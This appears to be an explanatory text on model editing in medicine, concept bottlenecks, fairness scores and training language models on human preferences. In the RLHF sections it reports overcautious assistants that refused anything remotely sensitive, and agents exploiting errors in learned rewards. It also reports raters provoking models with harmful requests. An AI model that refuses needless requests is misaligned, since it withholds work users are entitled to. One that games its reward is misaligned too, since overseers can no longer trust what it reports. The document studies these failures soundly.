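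They found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In another test, 100 versions of a language model judged how similar two sentences were, and all agreed closely with human ratings. But the versions differed widely in how strongly they linked professions to men or women, and the correlation between these links and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Ten models for reading retinal scans also differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test.

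In each case a random seed had settled something that a hospital or a user might care about. An engineer who knows what to look for can make the choice deliberately. Let $L(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$, and $L^*$ the lowest loss in the class $\mathcal{F}$ under consideration. The equally good models form the set

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. Researchers call this the Rashomon set. According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), the statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for cases in which many different models are about equally accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that some of the models in the set may be fairer than others, or easier to read.

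*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric argument that a large set of good models will usually contain simple ones. If every complex model has a simple one close to it, then each separate region of good complex models contains at least one good simple model. The argument depends on having many good models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes this abundance to noise in the world, and warns that the effect may be weaker in problems with little noise. Predicting whether a patient will survive an illness is a noisy problem, so medicine is a promising field for simple models.

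### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known example of editing a model's form comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

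Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern in the data was real. Patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

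The networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't find out what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate than the networks.

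Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted an additive model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death and $b_0$ sets the baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve that the algorithm learns for one input, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for a pair of inputs. The model used only ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. Because the terms are added together, a doctor can see everything an input contributes on its own by looking at its graph.

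The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, as the old rule had. Suppose the term was −0.3 for patients with asthma (an invented figure). About 10.9% of all patients died, which corresponds to log-odds of −2.1. For an asthmatic patient who is average in every other respect, the possible edits have these effects:

| Asthma term | Log-odds of death | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (as learned) | −2.4 | 8.3% |
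| 0 (term deleted) | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| +0.3 (redrawn by an expert) | −1.8 | 14.1% |

Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average score. Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining is different from deleting its term, because the retrained model could recover part of the asthma effect from other inputs, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease.

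The additive model was much easier to read than two methods that combine many decision trees, and it was no less accurate. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 and 0.846 for the other two. On a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it tied with the better of those two methods. Doctors in the original project had divided measurements such as age into clinically meaningful ranges, but using those ranges in place of the learned curves lowered the AUC by about 0.01.

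The graphs also suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death. Researchers on the 1990s project had noticed neither pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that both have the same cause as the asthma pattern. They report neither the edited model's accuracy nor a test of whether intensive care explains the asthma effect.

### Editing curves by hand

Engineers could always change a term in a generalized additive model (GAM) by writing code. Wang, Kale and colleagues (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022) built GAM Changer, which lets doctors do so by selecting part of a curve on a screen. The tool shows how each edit changes accuracy and which groups of patients it affects, and keeps a history so that people can undo edits.

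A physician on the team used it to edit a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician smoothed away a peak at 96°F in the temperature curve because nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F. The curve also had small dips in risk between 104 and 105.5°F, so a child whose temperature fell in one of them might not trigger an alert.

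To remove these dips, the tool forces the curve to rise, or at least never fall, across the selected range. This is a monotonicity constraint. If the curve has the value $f_k$ in range $k$, and $n_k$ patients fall in that range, the software looks for new values $g_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_k n_k\,(g_k - f_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_1 \le g_2 \le g_3 \le \dots$$

The software averages values that are out of order and leaves the rest unchanged. With equal numbers of patients in each range, scores of 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1 become 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.1. The software also preserves plateaus, which mattered for breathing rate because a straight line through that curve would have erased a flat stretch where children often have asthma or bronchiolitis and don't need treatment for sepsis.

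A constraint can be harmful if the belief behind it is wrong. For example, sepsis risk is high at both very low and very high body temperatures, so a rule that risk always rises with temperature would be dangerous. One data scientist who tried the tool liked being able to constrain parts of a curve separately, because in his work both children and elderly people make more insurance claims than people of ages in between.

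The team also edited the pneumonia model, in which predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to about that of someone 30 years younger. They set the risk for patients over 100 equal to that of slightly younger ones. Accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients fell by 0.0004, or two patients. This small drop is weak evidence that the edit was right, because the edit affected only 28 people in the sample and could not have lowered accuracy by more than 0.0056 even if the model got all of them wrong. Those 28 were disproportionately women, who live longer, and any harm to them would barely show in overall accuracy.

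Wang and colleagues then gave the tool to seven data scientists, along with a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay loans. The model gave a lower score to people with almost no debt than to people with a little. Five of the data scientists thought this made sense, since someone with no debt may have no experience of repaying it, but two of those five still removed the pattern. One argued that other inputs already covered experience with credit, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another left the pattern in place, and another would not change it without asking a finance expert.

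All seven participants gave the tool the top rating for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through the website of a software library for such models, so they were probably inclined to like it. The study shows that people can edit a model easily, and that competent people edit the same curve differently. It did not follow any patients or borrowers to find out whose edits were better.

A neural network doesn't have a separate curve for each input, so if the home-care assistant gave bad advice about one medicine, the pharmacist would have no term to delete. Companies more often steer such systems with written principles. But builders can force a network to pass its information through quantities that people understand.

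### Concepts that people can correct

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two stages. The first, $g$, predicts a short list of concepts that people have named, and the second, $h$, uses only that list to make the final prediction, $h(g(x))$. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints to grade arthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

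For each training example, people have to supply the concepts $c$ as well as the final answer $y$. Engineers can then train both stages together by lowering

$$\ell\big(h(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j \ell_j\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how closely the first stage must match the human concepts. Alternatively, they can train $g$ first and then train $h$ on its predictions (the sequential version), or train $h$ separately on the true concepts (the independent version).

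The table compares each version's errors with those of a standard network. The X-ray figures give the typical error on a scale from 0 to 3. For the last column, the researchers pasted pictures of each species onto one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing.

| Model | X-ray grade | Bird species | Birds on new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
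| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models' accuracy as comparable to that of standard networks. This is fair for the X-rays, where the sequential version also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. For birds, the bottleneck raised the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the bottleneck models did better than the standard network when the backgrounds changed, because many species share a wing colour, so the concepts were less tied to any one background.

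A theoretical result suggests when good concepts should save data. Suppose that everything is linear and that the input affects the answer only through $k$ concepts. Let $d$ be the number of inputs, and let $s$ be the noise in the concepts divided by the noise in the answer, both measured as variances. With enough data, the avoidable error of the independent version, as a fraction of the standard model's, is at most

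$$\frac{k/d + s}{1 + s}$$

With ten concepts, 1,000 inputs and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answer, this comes to 10%. If the experts left out a concept that matters, the assumption fails and the result no longer applies.

The model's main advantage is that a radiologist can correct a concept and see the grade change. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent version improved more than the others when all ten concepts were corrected, because its second stage had trained on true concept values. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. A company therefore has to estimate how often people will correct concepts before it decides how to train the model.

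With a small $\lambda$, training favoured the final grade so heavily that the value labelled "bone spur" no longer quite matched what a radiologist means by the term, and corrections slightly increased the error. Accuracy before correction is also a poor guide to how well corrections will work. Replacing the second stage with a simpler one left accuracy about the same but made corrections less effective, and the researchers could not explain why.

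In these tests, the software looked up the stored true value of each concept instead of asking a radiologist, so the gains are what a person who made no mistakes would achieve. Arthritis grades are also an easy case, since radiologists assign them by looking at these same concepts. Each correction changes the result for only one X-ray, unless the hospital stores it and trains the model on it later.

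### Whether people notice errors in a transparent model

Editing depends on someone noticing that a model is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a readable model helps with this, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The predictions were the same in nearly every case, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

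People who saw the model's formula, which used two facts about each apartment, were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw eight facts and no formula. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people adjusting its predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see this in the formula deviated less from the bad prediction than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average.

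Too much information seems to be the reason people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its mistakes. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

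The participants were not experts and could not change the model. A doctor who studies the asthma graph is looking for a fault in a general rule, a different task from spotting one bad prediction among many good ones. Still, the participants could see the bathroom rule and missed what it implied. A hospital that relies on doctors to find faults in a model with 56 graphs should probably have them write down what they expect before they look at the graphs.

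### How design choices move fairness scores

Most decisions about a model's form get little attention. An engineer may group ages into bands or drop a small category because that is common practice. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) examines such choices using multiverse analysis, a method borrowed from psychology that runs every combination of the options and compares the results.

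Their example predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They listed nine decisions, including whether to use race and sex as inputs, how to group age and income, which type of model to fit and where to set the cutoff. Each decision had between two and five options, which gives 61,440 combinations. They separately considered how an evaluator might test a finished model, for example by comparing racial groups one by one or putting all minorities together, and by testing on everyone or only on residents of one area. These evaluation options give 28 ways to test each model.

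They measured fairness by the equalised odds difference, which compares groups on the share of insured people the model correctly identifies and the share of uninsured people it wrongly labels as insured. The score is the larger of the two gaps, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is completely unfair.

An invented example shows how grouping can change the score. Suppose a model identifies 80% of insured people in the majority, 76% in a minority with 900 insured members and 50% in a minority with 100. If the evaluator keeps the groups separate, the largest gap is 0.30. If she combines the minorities, the same model identifies 73.4% of their insured members and the gap falls to 0.07. This assumes that the gap in wrong labels is smaller.

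Simson and colleagues report that choices about evaluation produced vastly different fairness scores for the same model. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair without changing it. Removing race from the inputs doesn't guarantee fairness, because other inputs are often correlated with it. A multiverse analysis can show which choices matter, but it covers only the options people list, and people still have to decide which are right.

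### When an expert should overrule the data

Expert knowledge is most useful when the data don't measure what the hospital needs to predict. The pneumonia records show how often asthmatic patients died with the usual care, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how often they would die without it. More records from similar hospitals would show the same pattern, so only someone who knows how doctors treated these patients can see the problem.

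Accuracy on held-out patients can't settle such a case and may even be misleading. The test patients with asthma received intensive care too, so a model that rates them as high-risk will look less accurate. Better evidence would come from hospitals that treat asthmatic patients differently. Caruana and colleagues point out that deliberately varying the care would usually be unethical.

Other odd patterns are easier to check, such as the jump in the pneumonia model's risk curve at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues thought the jump might be an accident of the sample, or that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They suggested training on another sample to see whether it persists. Wang and colleagues smoothed it out because it could cause patients just below that age to miss care. This edit improved the model if the jump was noise, but if doctors do treat older patients differently,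 it hid a problem the hospital would want to know about.

Experts are most likely to introduce their own errors into a model where there are few examples, as with patients over 100 years old. Their judgement may be the best information available in these cases, but if it is wrong, the test set will have too few similar examples to reveal the error. With plenty of examples, both the model's errors and the expert's would be visible.

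Many edits also express values. The physician who edited the sepsis model raised the risk score for very low blood pressure, although readings that low were probably measurement errors. He would rather treat a healthy child than miss a sick one. Wang and colleagues note that for prostate cancer screening the preference would be the opposite. Even for pneumonia, raising a risk score can be the less cautious choice. Caruana and colleagues point out that hospitals are dangerous for patients with weak immune systems, and that those at low risk are safer at home.

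Editing a model's curves cannot fix a badly chosen target. The sepsis model predicts whether a child received treatment, so its training data counts a child as healthy if doctors missed the sepsis. Similarly, a widely used US health system disadvantaged Black patients because it predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it.

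## Experiments that train models on human preferences

For many tasks, nobody can write down a good target for training. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers showed that a system can learn one from people's choices between pairs of outputs. They also found that optimizing too strongly for the learned target can make the results worse.

### Robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without showing them the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the two equal or skipped the pair. A neural network learned a reward function from their choices using the Bradley–Terry model, and the agent trained to maximize that reward. The agent kept producing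 new clips while people judged earlier ones.

People took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a driving game, it did better than a standard agent trained on the game's score. Random exploration rarely gets the car past its rivals, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences mean little.

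The method is most useful where no score exists. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the training would have worked with feedback from untrained contractors.

When the reward network learned only from clips gathered at the start of training, it captured only part of the goal, and the agents behaved strangely. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. DAgger rests on the same principle, that people need to judge the situations the learner reaches. Choosing clips by active learning, which meant selecting the pairs on which several reward networks disagreed most, did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random.

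Ibarz, Leike and colleagues then combined preferences with demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their agents beat plain imitation in seven of nine games, but the researchers reported cases in which agents exploited errors in the learned reward.

### Summaries that raters prefer

Language was a harder test, because people disagree about what makes a text good. In an earlier project, raters had favoured summaries that copied heavily from the source, but the researchers thought these were poor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often the raters agreed with them. Raters and researchers agreed on 77% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so much of the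 remaining disagreement was probably about taste.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts to train a reward model, then used that model to train a policy with a KL penalty. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

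The gain in quality was large, but it doesn't show that a model learns more from preferences than from labels for the same effort. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the researchers couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries. A model trained on those summaries might have closed some of the gap.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to requests of almost any kind. They started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet. About 40 contractors first supplied demonstrations for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs.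 The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train InstructGPT.

Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The table compares the 175-billion-parameter models on preference and gives the main results on other measures.

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Raters' preference | Preferred 85% of the time |
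| Preference when GPT-3's prompt includes worked examples | Preferred 71% of the time |
| Adding facts that are not in the supplied text | 21% of answers, against 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers to trick questions | About twice as many |
| Toxic answers when asked to be respectful | About 25% fewer |
| Toxic answers with no such request | No improvement |
| Toxic answers when asked to be toxic | Much more toxic |
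| Stereotypes about gender and other groups | No significant improvement |

Toxicity did not improve because the researchers put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. InstructGPT therefore learned to follow instructions, including harmful ones. In the final evaluation, the researchers told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. The least toxic model in the toxicity tests was one trained only on demonstrations, but raters liked its answers least, and it may simply have written very little.

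The instructions to raters also affected the model's answers. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT generated a statement that nobody could predict the result accurately and a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To save money, usually only one of them judged each comparison. To test whether the model had learned only these raters' tastes, the researchers hired others who had contributed no training data. The new raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training raters did. But both groups came from the same suppliers, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

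Preference training also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text reversed most of this loss, while a stronger KL penalty did not. The whole procedure needed little computation, with the reinforcement learning using less than 2% of the amount used to train GPT-3.

### What harmlessness data added

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made safety a separate training target. Raters working for Anthropic held conversations with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful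 answer. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmfulness.

The researchers trained some assistants on the helpfulness data alone and others on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data, which let them estimate what the harmlessness data added. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Those trained on both sets were much less harmful and still very helpful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the same company, also describes the combined model as significantly more harmless.

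Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict directly as training aims. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, as did one trained only on harmlessness at picking the more helpful answer. One would expect this if raters reward detail in ordinary conversations, since the more detailed answer to a question about robbing a bank is usually the more dangerous.

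The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected large reward models less than small ones. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training lowered the smallest model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the largest model's by only 1.5%. A large enough model can apparently learn to recognize the kind of request and score the answer accordingly.

Comparisons between finished products provide weaker evidence of the value of safety data. Meta's report on its language model *Llama 2* (2023) describes human ratings of answers to about 2,000 prompts written to provoke unsafe replies. The models differed in much more than their safety data, and the report warns that its content standards probably favoured Meta's own models. Later fine-tuning for another purpose can weaken any protection that training on safety data gives.

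### Needless refusals

Earlier in the project, many of Bai and colleagues' assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

The scores supported this. On harmful requests, the assistant already scored near the top of the range in the raters' data, but on ordinary ones it scored around the middle. Refusing is easy to learn and scores close to the maximum, so more data of the same kind would have added little.

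The team's data collection method made this worse. Raters picked the more harmful answer at each turn, and the conversation continued from there, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few excellent replies to dangerous requests, such as ones that explain the danger and try to change the person's mind. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues also recommended that others ask raters to pick the best answer instead of the worst.

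When most requests are harmless, even a low rate of needless refusals can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose one in a hundred messages to the home-care assistant is dangerous, and it refuses 99% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it will refuse 99 dangerous ones and 495 harmless ones, so five out of six refusals are mistakes. A company that tests its assistant only on dangerous messages would miss this. The company also needs to test harmless messages, preferably ones that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about the largest safe dose.

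Bai and colleagues also tried a filter for harmful requests that needs almost no examples of them. It measures how far a request lies from ordinary ones in the language model's internal representation. Without any harmful examples, the best version ranked a harmful request as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time, and ten examples raised this to 94%. But because the filter detects unusual requests, it could also reject a patient's question about a rare condition.

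### Changes to the method since 2022

Engineers have since found alternatives to most parts of this procedure. DPO removes the need for a separate reward model. *Constitutional AI* kept human choices for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. Where a program can check the answer, as with many problems in mathematics and coding, a verifiable reward can replace the raters. But Anthropic still uses the preferences of paid workers.

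### When more training makes answers worse

Stiennon and colleagues measured overoptimisation with human raters. They trained several policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with ones written by people. Mild optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but raters liked the summaries less and less, until the model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

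Tracing this curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human raters. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the truth. They used it to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

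Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. Two simple curves fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive and have different values for the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast the answers improve at first, and $b$ describes how fast overoptimisation reduces that gain.

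To find the peak for best-of-N, set the slope $a - 2bd$ to zero. This gives $d = a/2b$, where the gold score is $a^2/4b$. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ as invented values. The peak is then at $d = 2.5$ with a score of 1.25. For best-of-N the KL divergence is $\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$, so each distance corresponds to a number of drafts:

| Drafts ($N$) | Distance ($d$) | Gold score ($R$) |
|---|---|---|
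| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, sixteen drafts achieve about four-fifths of the greatest possible gain. The decline afterwards is slow because the distance grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. The slope of its curve is $a - b - b\log d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where it equals $b\,d$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the score peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5, and the whole gain is lost when $d$ reaches about 12. The formula fails very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

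Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data with up to 1,000 drafts, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help. With Stiennon and colleagues' human raters, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, so the returns diminished. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues' experiments did not yield an explicit law for the amount of preference data.

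The KL penalty helped less than its wide use suggests. It increased the learned reward the policy reached at a given distance from the starting model, but it didn't improve the gold score at that distance. Its effect was similar to stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

They also asked why the gold score falls at all. Suppose that the learned reward equals the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and that both follow a normal distribution. When training raises the learned reward, the expected share of the increase that is real is

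$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If true quality and the reward model's errors have equal variance, half the apparent gain in quality is real. This explains why a policy turns out worse than its reward indicates, but true quality would still keep rising. It would fall only with a different kind of error, such as errors that grow as answers become less like those the raters compared.

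Bai and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training improved their assistant. They updated it roughly every week and had raters compare the new version's answers. To rule out the effect of having more data, they trained two assistants on equal numbers of comparisons. One used only comparisons from the first round, while the other used a mixture that included answers from improved models. Raters clearly preferred the second assistant. Raters' choices also became harder to predict as answers improved. The final reward model predicted them correctly 74% of the time for the earliest answers but 67% for the latest.

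Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, so that the policy gains less from an error that only one model makes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites three papers in which such methods reduced the damage.

DPO has the same problem, even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when another language model, GPT-4, judges quality. A simple parabola in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

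### What a simulated judge leaves out

Gao and colleagues' gold model always labels the same pair of answers the same way, while InstructGPT's raters disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of comparisons. Human raters also get tired and misread answers. With all these errors in the data, the peak might come sooner.

The gold model was also trained on the judgments of InstructGPT's raters, so it reflects their preferences. If those raters were too easily impressed by a confident tone, the gold model would score confident answers too highly, and its scores would keep rising while the answers got worse. The smaller models share its basic design, so they could make the same errors. The curves therefore measure how far a reward model departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

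Bai and colleagues tried a check with human data that took fewer resources. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other to score it. The two models' scores agreed until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the score from the model used in training was higher. A gap like this is a useful warning, but its absence proves little because both reward models learned from the same group of raters and could make the same mistakes.

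### Longer answers

Preference training tends to make answers longer. Stiennon and colleagues limited summaries to 48 tokens (short fragments of text), but their models' summaries still grew longer with training. Length explained about a third of the gap in raters' preferences between their larger preference-trained model and its imitation-trained counterpart. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, so most of the improvement did not come from length.

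Their reward model also gave length more weight than people did. The researchers had raters make small edits that improved a summary. When the edits also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Because adding a sentence is easier than improving one, training can exploit this small error on every prompt.

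*A Long Way to Go* (2023) concludes from experiments on three datasets that RLHF relies on longer answers to a surprising extent, and questions whether some reported improvements were real. Correcting for length during training may not be enough. In the experiments with DPO-like methods, a length correction changed the balance between win rate and distance from the starting model, but overoptimisation remained and may have got worse.

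A longer answer can be better. If a patient asks about a missed tablet, a sentence on when to call a doctor is worth adding, but four more paragraphs might hide that advice. A company can tell useful additions from padding only by comparing answers of similar length.

### Wider use, less variety

What models learn from preferences often carries over to new tasks. Stiennon and colleagues' model learned from Reddit posts, yet it summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and little of it involved code. The evidence for InstructGPT is weaker because it consists of examples the researchers picked.

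At the same time, answers become less varied. Bai and colleagues observed that models trained with reinforcement learning typically spread their probability over a much narrower range of outputs. Entropy measures this spread:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log_2 \pi(y)$$

Theory suggests that some narrowing is unavoidable. In the earlier example of two drafts, training at $\beta = 3$ turned an even split into 95 to 5 and reduced the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.29.

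The loss would be greater if raters also had a slight preference for familiar wording, which is known as typicality bias. Suppose that this preference adds $c\log\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ to the reward, where $c$ is a small positive number. The best policy then becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y)^{\,1+\beta c}\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

If the starting model gives two equally good answers 80% and 20% of the time, then with $\beta = 3$ and $c = 0.2$ the rarer answer falls to about 10%. To find out whether real raters have this bias, researchers would need raters to compare equally good answers that differ in how familiar they sound.

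A model can appear less biased after preference training because its answers vary less. Bai and colleagues' models became more than ten times less likely to complete sentences such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. When the researchers rephrased the test so that the models did use gendered words, the large models showed much the same gender bias as the original language model does when it keeps to its more likely answers. Training made the models' tone towards racial and religious groups more positive but left the underlying associations largely in place.

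Narrower answers also make the next round of feedback less informative, because raters see fewer real alternatives. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by collecting comparisons from several versions of the assistant at once. Another problem, according to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), is that a language model's probabilities often match how frequently it is right, but may stop doing so after preference training. If that happened to the home-care assistant, a rule that sends uncertain answers to a pharmacist would miss some of the wrong ones.

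## Surveys, audits and tests of the people who give feedback

Experiments on preference training usually measure success by raters' choices, so they can't show whether those choices were good. Other researchers have examined the raters and their answers directly.

### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mistakes in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they had trained models pick out the suspicious ones. For each example, a model that had not trained on its label gave a probability to every possible label. The researchers then ranked the examples by the margin

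$$p(\text{given label}) - \max_{\text{other labels}} p(\text{label})$$

which is strongly negative when the model is confident that a different label is right. Five online workers looked at each flagged example, or at a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

About half the flagged labels were wrong. This puts the average error rate at 3.3% or more, with individual datasets ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels (about 6%) failed the check. Experts then reviewed 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the model had not flagged and found fault with 16% of their labels, which raises the estimate for ImageNet to about 20%. But more than half of these extra cases are pictures that fit two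 categories, so their labels are incomplete rather than false.

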